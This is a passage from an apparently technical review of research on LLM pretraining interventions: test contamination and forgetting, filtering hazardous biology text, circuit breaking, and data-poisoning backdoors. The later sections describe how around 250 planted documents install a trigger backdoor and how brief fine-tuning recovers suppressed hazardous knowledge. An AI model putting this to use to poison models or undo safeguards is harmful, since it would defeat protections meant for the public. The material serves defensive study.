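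For larger models, Bordt and colleagues started from public checkpoints of OLMo-1B at step 369,000 and OLMo-7B at step 300,000. They inserted four copies of every question from four of the benchmarks and resumed training on OLMo's own data. Accuracy on the inserted benchmarks rose by an average of 15 points in the 1B model and 17 in the 7B model. The 1B model lost 96% of its gain within 1% of its remaining training, and the 7B model lost 87% within 13%. By then, two of the 7B model's four benchmark scores were no longer significantly different from the clean scores, and the other two were still about 2 points too high.

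The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one and needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget. When the researchers stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by 5.9, it lined up closely with the larger model's.

Both designs therefore showed forgetting, but possibly at different speeds. At about 4.2M tokens a batch, OLMo-1B lost 96% of its advantage over roughly 15B tokens, or about 0.6 of its compute-optimal amount. If OLMo-7B used batches of the same size, it lost 87% of its advantage over about 0.8 of its compute-optimal amount. The small from-scratch model still had a measurable advantage at every level of contamination after a full compute-optimal amount. This looks slower, but the small model's advantage might have counted as measurable even if it was only 2 points, which is what OLMo-7B kept on two benchmarks. The paper gives the small model's remaining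 advantage only as a plot, so the results are compatible but don't show that the rates are equal.

The OLMo runs also lack a clean control trained for just as long, so any ordinary improvement over those steps makes the forgetting look less complete than it was. The OLMo-7B run took six weeks on four H100s, or about 4,000 chip-hours, which is a fifth of what Tice and colleagues estimate for training and post-training a model of the same size from scratch. Nearly all of the compute goes to training long enough after inserting the questions to watch the effect fade.

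### Early, late or evenly spaced

Bordt and colleagues sorted the questions in their from-scratch models' training text by average position to see whether later questions affected the final score more, as they should if models forget. Questions whose copies were spread most evenly over the run had the largest effect, ahead of those bunched near the end. Early questions had the smallest effect, as expected.

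In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in machine translation, with models of 1B and 8B parameters. They trained each model once on 325B tokens of clean text and saved checkpoints. For each contaminated version, they resumed from a checkpoint, replaced a little of the text that came next with test sentences and their translations, and finished training with the original settings. Each model's clean run was the baseline for all its contaminated versions.

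This branching saved 53.6% of the training budget compared with starting every version from scratch. The saving is limited because a branch that leaves the clean run at 30% of training still has to complete the other 70%. Each branch keeps the optimizer settings and learning-rate schedule of the original run, so it should end up close to a from-scratch run with the same sentences at the same points in training. But a branch can't reproduce contamination before the branching point, and even the "uniform" condition here covers only 30% to 90% of training.

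The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. With copies inserted at the 90% mark, the 8B model's final score for English to German was 31.0 without contamination, 34.3 with one copy, 40.6 with ten and 47.6 with a hundred. The 1B model's corresponding scores were 21.7, 23.4, 25.6 and 28.7. Scores in these branches were inflated more with more copies and in the larger model, as in the from-scratch runs with multiple-choice questions. Across language pairs, the 8B model's scores rose about 2.5 times as much as the 1B model's.

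Copies added early in training caused the highest peak in scores but the smallest lasting effect. On German-to-English translation with 100 copies, for example, the 8B model's score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 steps. The clean model finished at 33.6, so the gain shrank from at least 36 points to about 6. Copies added 90% of the way through training caused a lower peak but a higher final score, and copies spread between 30% and 90% tended to give the highest final score.

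Kocyigit and colleagues therefore question whether experiments that add test data to a finished model exaggerate its effect in real pretraining. Their results support this concern for leaks early in training, but not for leaks scattered throughout the data, which the researchers consider more realistic. Scattered leaks inflated the final score more than a burst of test data late in training did. A short continued run can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect, depending on the kind of leak it is meant to represent.

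### Five copies in a trained model, thousands in a new one

Two papers from January 2026 used problems that a model must solve in writing instead of multiple-choice questions. They had opposite designs, and their findings seem to conflict on what happens when developers fine-tune a contaminated model.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, started from four finished base models with 0.5B to 4B parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3. They write that full pretraining would have been the ideal test but that they lacked the compute. They trained each model on another 25B tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the contaminated version, they added to the first 2B tokens five copies of the test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They also trained a second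 version of each model on the same mixture without the test problems, a control that most continued runs lack.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34M to 344M parameters from scratch, on the compute-optimal amount of text. They shuffled between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, into the training text, and trained a separate model for each number of copies. They describe the design of Bordt and colleagues, which puts several levels of contamination in one model, as needing less compute but messier. That design also let Bordt's team reach 1.6B parameters, and the check on held-out questions suggests that combining the levels in one model did little harm to the results.

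Small leaks are harder to detect when models have to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models trained on up to ten copies of the test questions solved hardly more problems than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, while a model writing out a memorised solution has to reproduce dozens or hundreds of tokens without straying from it. The models had learned little beyond the wording, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers.

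Their other measure, test loss, is more sensitive and showed an effect from even one copy of the test set. It is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the reference solutions, so lower is better. From the trend in their clean models, the researchers estimated the lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach, and almost every contaminated model had a loss below that. The estimate is a striking illustration of memorisation, but it isn't a reliable forecast because it extrapolates from five small models to infinite compute.

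#### Fading

Both teams found that training on fresh text weakens the effect of contamination. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's continued-training runs, scores on the test problems rose sharply during the first 2B tokens and then fell back. After 25B tokens, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for models that had seen enough copies of the test questions, because forgetting the memorised text outweighed the gain in general ability.

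The two results support each other less directly than they seem to. In the continued runs, training went on for 23B clean tokens after the copies stopped, so the result shows what happens after a leak ends. The from-scratch runs show what happens as a leak becomes a smaller share of the data. Their copies were shuffled evenly through the text, so longer runs had more clean text between copies but still had some copies near the end. This may be why the gap nearly closed in the continued runs, while the from-scratch paper reports only that it narrowed.

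#### Supervised fine-tuning

The disagreement is about the next stage, post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim fine-tuned both versions of each model on the benchmarks' official training problems, which don't include the test problems, and the gap returned. They got a similar result with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and rewards the better ones. The contaminated model finished more than 2 points ahead in every reported case but one, and the lead reached 4 points for the smallest model. They conclude that clean text had hidden the leaked information but not erased it.

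Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned on official training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss when pretraining included fewer than ten copies of the test set, had no effect at ten copies, and raised the loss above ten. They note that this contrasts with an earlier version of the other paper, and call its use of continued pretraining a "key methodological difference".

The number of copies is probably enough to explain this, without the starting point. The continued runs used five copies, and with fewer than ten copies the from-scratch models also improved with fine-tuning. The results differ only at higher levels of contamination, which Kocyigit and Yildirim did not test. A model that has memorised the test set almost perfectly can hardly improve on it, and any change to its weights is likely to damage what it memorised. Consistent with this, fine-tuning made the from-scratch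 models better at altered versions of the test problems in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning to solve such problems while losing the solutions they had memorised.

The two papers also make different comparisons. One compares a contaminated model with a clean model after both are fine-tuned, and the other compares a contaminated model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a clean model's score from 30% to 50% and lowers a heavily contaminated model's score from 95% to 80%. The contaminated model has become worse, but it still scores 30 points higher because of the contamination. With light contamination, the clean model might again go from 30% to 50% while the contaminated model goes from 31% to 53%. In this case the contaminated model has improved, and its advantage from contamination has grown from 1 point to 3. Both cases are invented but fit the published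 findings, and neither depends on whether the model began from random weights.

The design could still matter, but these experiments can't isolate its effect. Kocyigit and Yildirim held the learning rate at a low value, typical of the end of pretraining. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the rate for their largest model peaked at about 0.001 before falling to zero, so the model trained on many of the copies while its weights were changing quickly. The Qwen and Gemma models could also already do mathematics and write code, so they may have been better able to use a weakly memorized solution. Separating these explanations would require contaminating a model from scratch with about five copies, training it on clean text until the gap closes, and then fine-tuning it.

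#### How solid the returning gap is

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude more about hidden contamination than their evidence supports. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. For two models with accuracy near 50%, their formula gives a margin of error of almost 4 points on the difference, so most of the reported gaps would not be convincing on their own. The margin is probably too wide, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same problems. But the formula also leaves out the variation between training runs, which would widen the margin. The best evidence for hidden contamination is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

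A gap could also appear because the contaminated model had more training on that type of problem, whether or not it had memorised the answers. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) tested this in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large on the test examples of several summarisation and question-answering datasets, then fine-tuned it on the training examples. For comparison, they gave other copies of the model an equal number of examples from the same datasets that were not in the test set. They also mixed in 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to reduce the advantage of having seen the test data very recently.

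In summarisation, contaminated models usually beat a model that had only been fine-tuned, but models given other examples from the same dataset did about as well. Most of the apparent benefit of contamination therefore came from practice with the task. If the researchers had compared the contaminated models only with an untreated model, they would have attributed all of the benefit to the leaked answers. GPT-2 is small and old, so the result may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI never released its training data, so the weights may already have been contaminated before the experiment, and the researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound.

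Kocyigit and Yildirim partly answer this objection by also testing their models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no extra advantage on these, which suggests that the gap on the original problems came from memory. After GRPO, they were ahead on both benchmarks as well. The researchers take this as a sign that the models gained more general skill from the leaked problems through reinforcement learning. The gain on HumanEval is better evidence for that than the gain on GSM-Plus, because remembering an original problem may help with the altered one.

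If the returning gap is real, the contamination that Bordt and colleagues describe as completely forgotten could have left a hidden trace in either design. By "completely forgotten", they mean that the model no longer answers the inserted questions more accurately than others. They didn't fine-tune their models afterwards to check whether a gap would return.

### The estimate depends on when training stops

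The table puts the main results side by side, with the amount of clean training that followed the last copy.

| Study and model | Start | Copies | Clean training after the last copy | Peak inflation | Final inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, 1.6B | Random weights | 4 | Almost none | Not applicable | 16 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Checkpoint | 4 | 1% of the remaining run | 15 points | 0.6 points |
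| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Checkpoint | 4 | 13% of the remaining run | 17 points | 2 points |
| Kocyigit and colleagues, 8B, German to English | Checkpoint at 30% | 100 | About 100,000 steps | At least 36 BLEU | About 6 BLEU |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim, 0.5B to 4B | Finished base models | 5 | 23B tokens | Clear spike | Near zero, then mostly 2 to 4 points after post-training |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 34M to 344M | Random weights | Up to 10 | Almost none | Not applicable | Little change in problems solved |

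In both designs, more copies and larger models increased inflation, and fresh text reduced it. Continued runs would have been enough to find the direction of these effects. However, the evidence for the effect of repetition comes from different papers, because the OLMo and Qwen experiments each used only one number of copies.

Continued training reproduces the size of the effect much less well. Four copies raised the from-scratch 1.6B model's accuracy by 15.6 points. In OLMo-1B, the gain right after insertion was 15 points, or 96% of the from-scratch gain. After another 1% of the remaining training, it was 0.6 points, or 4%. Neither percentage is precise, because the models, questions and baselines differ, but the two OLMo-1B measurements differ only in how long the researchers kept training after insertion.

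The from-scratch figure also depends on how much text the model was trained on. It comes from a model trained on the compute-optimal amount, while OLMo-1B had already been trained on about 66 times its compute-optimal amount when the questions were added. A fairer comparison would be an OLMo model trained from scratch with four copies of the questions spread over the entire run. In the small models, even 12 copies had no measurable effect at 15 times the compute-optimal amount, so the inflation in that OLMo model would probably be close to zero. By that comparison, the score right after insertion is a large overestimate and the later one is about right. Bordt and Pawelczyk have since repeated the from-scratch experiment in OLMo-2, as one of ten experiments in a single training run.

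Researchers who use continued training to simulate a leak at a known point in pretraining should therefore train on fresh text for as long as the real run would have, and report the score along the way. This isn't enough for leaks scattered through the data, because a model memorizes repeated text more strongly when the copies are spaced out than when they come in a short burst. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other data interventions. Bordt and colleagues limit their claims about forgetting to benchmark questions and warn that unique strings, such as personal information, may behave differently.

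## 2025: Models trained without hazardous biology text

Contamination experiments add text to the training data, whereas filtering removes it, and a continued run starts from a checkpoint already trained on that text. If models forget hazardous material once it stops appearing, a developer could filter only the last stage of training. Otherwise, the developer has to filter from the start.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of filtering from the start. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers had mostly tried to make such models safe after pretraining, but attackers could usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models from random weights on text with most of the hazardous biology removed. They did not run the matching experiment with continued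 pretraining, so evidence about it has to come from their other experiments and from later work.

### A word list and a classifier

Each model has 6.9B parameters and trained on 500B tokens of web text, then on 50B tokens of midtraining data, the same sizes that Tice and colleagues later used. Half of the midtraining data was fresh web text. The rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions with answers. The researchers included more science than usual because they wanted the unfiltered model to score well enough on the biology test that filtering could lower its score.

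Both filters start with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted the terms from about 15,000 biology papers that experts had collected for their relevance to biological threats. Both filters flag any document that contains at least two of the terms. The strict filter removes every flagged document. The looser filter passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise hazardous text, and removes only those that score above a threshold. The strict filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents, and the looser one removed 4.96% of midtraining documents.

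Both filters removed too much. On a labelled set of papers and web pages, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the looser filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550B tokens in total. Building and running the filters added less than 1% to the compute for one model.

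### Two tests of proxy knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues measured proxy knowledge, meaning background facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Their questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of four-option questions written by subject experts. The original benchmark is easy to game. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers dropped those 405 and used the remaining 868 as their multiple-choice test.

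In the second test, the model never sees the list of options. For each of the four answers a, the researchers compute

score(a) = log p(a | question) ÷ length of a

and count the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer tokens. This completion test has 1,076 questions, after the removal of those that make no sense without the options, such as "all of the above". Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

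### Strict and loose filters at each stage

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of the two filters across the two stages. The table gives the results as percentages. The general score is the average score on four ordinary benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Completion | Average proxy score | General score |
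|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Strict | Loose | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Loose | Loose | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Loose | Strict | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

Filtering lowered the average proxy score by 9 to 10 points. The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 59% to 67% of that margin. On the completion test, filtering removed nearly all of the margin above chance. General ability hardly changed.

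The choice of midtraining filter made almost no difference. A stricter midtraining filter lowered the average by 0.5 points with strict pretraining filtering and raised it by 0.5 points with loose pretraining filtering. Differences this small are noise. On a test of 868 questions, chance alone can move a score near 35% by about 3 points either way, and O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different places. They also trained only one model per combination.

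The looser midtraining filter was sufficient, but the grid doesn't show whether midtraining data needs filtering at all. Both midtraining filters removed many of the same documents, and no model in the grid trained on filtered web text and then on unfiltered midtraining data.

### The model nobody trained

The grid also has no model filtered only in midtraining. That model would be the continued run, because it would start from an unfiltered checkpoint at 500B tokens and train on 50B tokens of filtered text. Without it, the suite has no exact or near pair, so a share reproduced can't be calculated from its main results.

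The missing run would be fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining, and the suite's model card, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, also lists checkpoints from the same point in filtered runs. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes about 15,600 H100 hours. Midtraining uses one eleventh of the tokens, so the extra model would take about 1,400 H100 hours, or roughly $2,500 at the hourly rate that Tice and colleagues used.

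The document counts suggest that a filter applied only in midtraining would miss most of the documents it is meant to remove. The strict filter flagged about 35 million documents in pretraining and 8 million in midtraining, so an unfiltered checkpoint has already trained on about four fifths of them. But these counts may understate the importance of midtraining, because most of the documents removed at that stage were scientific papers, which probably teach more of the relevant facts than a web page that happens to mention a virus. Proxy scores for the checkpoints at 500B tokens would show how much of the knowledge the models learned in each stage, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report them.

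### More training on harmless text

The experiment closest to the missing run tested whether ordinary use would weaken the safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the unfiltered model, this amounts to a short continued run on text with little hazardous biology. If its proxy score fell towards those of the filtered models, late filtering would look promising.

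It is unclear whether the score fell. O'Brien and colleagues show the scores only in a plot, and their discussion covers the filtered models, whose scores did not rise, and the models with post-training safeguards. Even a flat score would be weak evidence against late filtering, because the training was probably too short and its learning rate too low to erase much. The setup matched their fine-tuning attacks, which used about 300M tokens, or less than 1% of the midtraining stage, at one fifteenth of the peak learning rate in pretraining.

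The appendix does report numbers for a smaller experiment. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 36M tokens of general multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the word list flagged. The unfiltered model therefore continued training on filtered text, with the filtered model as a comparison.

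| Model | Multiple-choice proxy score before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55 | 45.62 | +2.07 |
| Filtered (strict, then loose) | 33.87 | 35.83 | +1.96 |

The unfiltered model's score rose instead of falling. Filtering from scratch had lowered the score by 9.68 points, so the continued run reproduced −21% of that effect. The filtered model improved by almost the same amount, which suggests that both models got better at answering multiple-choice questions. After accounting for that, the continued run recovered none of the effect. At 36M tokens, the run was far too short to predict the result of training on 50B, but it shows how a continued run can mislead when the new text also gives practice at the test.

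### Suppressing what a model already knows

Circuit breaking goes further than late filtering because it trains the model on hazardous text to disable what the model has learned from such text. It adds small trainable matrices to several layers of a finished model. Training keeps the model's internal activations close to their original values on harmless text, but pushes them to be orthogonal to those values on hazardous text, meaning the two sets of numbers no longer point in a similar direction. This is meant to disrupt the internal information the model would have used to answer.

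O'Brien and colleagues applied this to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, which also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its activations. They then compared the resulting models with models trained from scratch on filtered data.

| Test | Filtered from scratch | Unfiltered, then circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | Well below the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
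| Completion, no attack | About chance | Slightly higher than filtering |
| Sixteen worked examples in the prompt | Below the unfiltered model | Lower still |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | Score does not rise | Protection soon lost |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Most resistant | Far less resistant |

Before any fine-tuning, the two approaches score about equally well. A researcher might conclude from those scores alone that a developer can train on all the text and deal with the hazardous parts later.

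For the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300M tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice updating only small added matrices. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training safeguards did. They plot the scores during the attack but don't print the values.

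The Wikipedia result is more informative about late filtering. Fine-tuning on articles mostly about other subjects restored the circuit-broken model's biology scores. The model couldn't have learned all those facts from the articles, since training on the same articles didn't change the filtered models' scores. The knowledge must still have been in its weights after circuit breaking, and it survived the Wikipedia training as well. Circuit breaking targets hazardous knowledge directly and still left it easy to recover, so late filtering, which only withholds further hazardous text for a while, is unlikely to remove it.

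This is still an argument by analogy. Circuit breaking is brief and changes only added matrices, whereas midtraining on 50B tokens would update all the weights over almost 12,000 steps. In the contamination experiments, training on enough fresh text could remove most of the advantage gained from seeing four copies of a test question. Hazardous facts probably last longer than that advantage because many documents repeat them in different words, but nobody has measured this in these models.

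Filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant abstract well when it was in the prompt, because filtering kept the facts out of their training data without removing their ability to read. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail at these questions even with the abstract, and the combination gave the best protection overall. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

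Running 10,000 training steps is not a large obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and cite an estimate that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### False documents in midtraining

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous knowledge with falsehoods. Anthropic's alignment team had reported earlier in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents could change what it treats as true. If this also worked for hazardous biology, a developer could give a filtered model wrong answers instead of none, and an attacker would first have to correct them.

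The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP-Bio papers in two ways. One version changed technical names and numbers in ways a non-expert would not notice. The other was much cruder and replaced the content with jumbled school-level biology. They mixed each version into the midtraining data of a separate model whose training data was otherwise strictly filtered in both stages.

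The false documents slightly slowed the models' learning during fine-tuning attacks, as measured by the multiple-choice test. On the other tests, the documents were more likely to raise proxy scores than to lower them. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, since false statements shouldn't teach correct facts. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess the right option without knowing the answer. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors, so the models had no consistent false account to learn.

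The second explanation also points to a difference between the two experiments other than the stage of training. A model is much more likely to adopt a false claim when all the documents support it, as in Anthropic's experiment, than when they contain thousands of unrelated mistakes, as in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* also had a far broader target, a whole field of knowledge. The two results therefore don't show that false documents work in fine-tuning but fail in midtraining. Neither experiment tested them from scratch. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had already finished 500B tokens of pretraining when the documents first appeared.

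### Starting the filter late

No published study appears to have taken a model trained on unfiltered text, continued training it on text with hazardous biology removed, and compared it with a model trained from scratch on such filtered text. Later work has mostly trained models from scratch. For instance, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains models of protein sequences with different levels of filtering and measures how much fine-tuning compute is needed to restore the lost ability.

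The closest test of a late start is in an appendix by Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. Their filter works on individual tokens. In the version relevant here, flagged tokens stay in the document but don't count towards the training objective:

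L(x) = m₁ log p(x₁) + m₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + m₃ log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context, but receives no reward for predicting them. A recipe that mentions an allergy keeps its other words, whereas a document filter would have to keep or discard the whole page.

Rathi and Radford noted that a developer might prefer to filter only part of the data, or only the midtraining stage, to save effort. They tested this by training models with up to 521M parameters and switching the filter on at different points. Switching it on partway amounts to continued training, but without the learning-rate reset that complicates the results of Korbak and colleagues.

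The measure is a compute slowdown. Rathi and Radford take a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

When their largest models, with 1.8B parameters, were trained with filtering throughout, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for a stronger token filter that also hides the medical words. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it around ten times less effective. They call filtering only towards the end "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

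When a delay in filtering cuts the slowdown tenfold, the effect on the model's predictions shrinks by much less. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so the rise in the logarithm of the loss is proportional to the logarithm of the slowdown. The paper shows the delayed runs only as curves, so the figures here are invented. Suppose filtering from the start gave a slowdown of 1,000, and starting 40% of the way through training cut it to 100. The base-10 logarithms are 3 and 2, so the delayed run would reproduce two thirds of the effect on the logarithm of the loss. If the slowdowns were 100 and 10, it would reproduce half. These examples suggest that a filter switched on at 40% still has a substantial effect.

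Midtraining in *Deep Ignorance* began after 91% of the tokens, much later than 40%. If the trend found by Rathi and Radford carries over, filtering that stage alone would have reproduced only a small part of the 9-to-10-point drop. This is a large extrapolation, because Rathi and Radford's models were less than a tenth of the size and their training had no separate midtraining stage with a raised learning rate and extra scientific text. Training the model missing from the grid, with only midtraining filtered, would settle the question.

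### Suppression works better late

A different intervention gives the opposite result. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data from the start. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on a selection of those documents, which changes the weights to make the medical text less probable. They trained models with 113M to about 1B parameters and counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

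For the largest model, an attacker needed 0.10M tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09M, about 20 times as many, to overcome filtering with suppression. The researchers then varied when suppression began. They kept the number of suppression steps the same by spacing them more closely in the late runs, and adjusted the strength of the steps to keep general ability about equal. Few comparisons of early and late starts control the dose this well. The table shows the number of tokens an attacker needed as a multiple of the number needed after filtering alone.

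| Model | Suppression from 0% | From 20% | From 60% | Share reproduced by the 60% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 130% |
| 224M | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 | 188% |
| 521M | 13.53 | Not reported | 16.01 | 120% |

The shares are calculated here relative to filtering alone, which is set to 1. At every size, suppression in the last 40% of training gave more resistance than the same number of suppression steps spread over the whole run. The closer spacing does not explain this, because equally close spacing from the start of training did not give the same resistance. However, starting late did more damage to related knowledge. At 521M parameters, it raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for starting early. Each result comes from a single pretraining run.

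Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppression damages features they share. Late suppression probably also works better because less ordinary training follows that could undo it. Neither reason applies to a late filter, which can only prevent learning that has not happened yet. Whether a continued run understates or exaggerates an intervention's effect therefore depends partly on whether the intervention withholds text or acts on what the model already knows.

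It may also be possible to intervene too late. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, an unlearning method that steers a model's activations on medical text towards a random direction, to filtered models after pretraining had ended. At the largest size, it raised the effort required of an attacker by only 47% over filtering alone, using as many medical tokens as the suppression steps had. But RMU also works differently from gradient ascent, so this result does not isolate the effect of timing. Isolating it would require running gradient ascent on the finished model.

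### How quickly an attacker catches up

A fine-tuning attack on a filtered model applies the reverse intervention through continued training, adding hazardous text instead of removing it. It tests whether concentrated training on this text at the end can reproduce the effect of including it throughout, as in the unfiltered model's training.

The studies differ widely on how much further training a filtered model needs to recover. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10M tokens, about 0.0005% of its pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as still resistant after 300M tokens. The gap between filtering and later suppression also shrinks when measured by the tokens needed to catch up. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8B model trained on document-filtered data needed only 1.5 times as many tokens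 to recover as one treated with RMU, although a model trained with their best token filter needed 13 times as many.

Size and subject may account for some of this, but the tests also measure different things. Loss on medical papers averages over every word, including the stock phrases and layout that all such papers share, and a model can learn those from a few dozen documents. A question in WMDP-Bio usually depends on a particular fact, which the model has to learn from the attacker's text. Late training on that text can therefore restore a model's command of a field's style almost at once while leaving many of the facts unlearned. Glarou and Jaggi partly checked for this by also scoring their models on medical questions during the attack. At the two largest sizes, the models with suppression still did worse on these questions than models with filtering alone, even after the attack had continued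 well past the point where both matched the unfiltered model's loss on papers.

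## 2025: Poisoned data and many experiments in one run

Developers can filter web text, but they have much less control over what other people put into it. Poisoning means planting documents in the hope that a future model will train on them and learn an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

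In poisoning experiments, unlike in late filtering, from-scratch and continued runs both start without the behaviour, because the ordinary text used to train the checkpoint almost certainly didn't contain the attacker's trigger. This should make the two kinds of run easier to compare.

### Which backdoors survive post-training

Because pretraining is expensive, early research on poisoning large language models mostly added the harmful data during fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead trained models with 604M to 7B parameters from scratch on 100B tokens of text. They poisoned 0.1% of the text, about 100M tokens, and trained separate models for each of four behaviours. They then post-trained each model.

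| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Above 1B parameters, leaks more than clean models do under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

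The gibberish backdoor also survived at a hundredth of that dose, about 1M tokens. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive, although its trigger often made the models produce broken text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complex behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this failure with the *Sleeper Agents* study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned backdoors into already trained models and found that safety training did not remove them. Zhang and colleagues argue that training from scratch may work quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model. The contrast is weak evidence for this, because Hubinger and colleagues also used larger models, different behaviours and a lot of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues did not test continued training themselves, and their from-scratch runs covered only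 about 5% of the text used to train the original OLMo models.

### A fixed number of documents

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, larger models require more poisoned documents because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch on a compute-optimal amount of text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models, far more repetition than is practical in most from-scratch studies.

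The backdoor was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues compared the models' writing with and without the trigger, using

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. Random characters have far higher perplexity because they are much harder to predict. An attack counted as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

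One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's compute-optimal training text and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, especially in the runs with 500.

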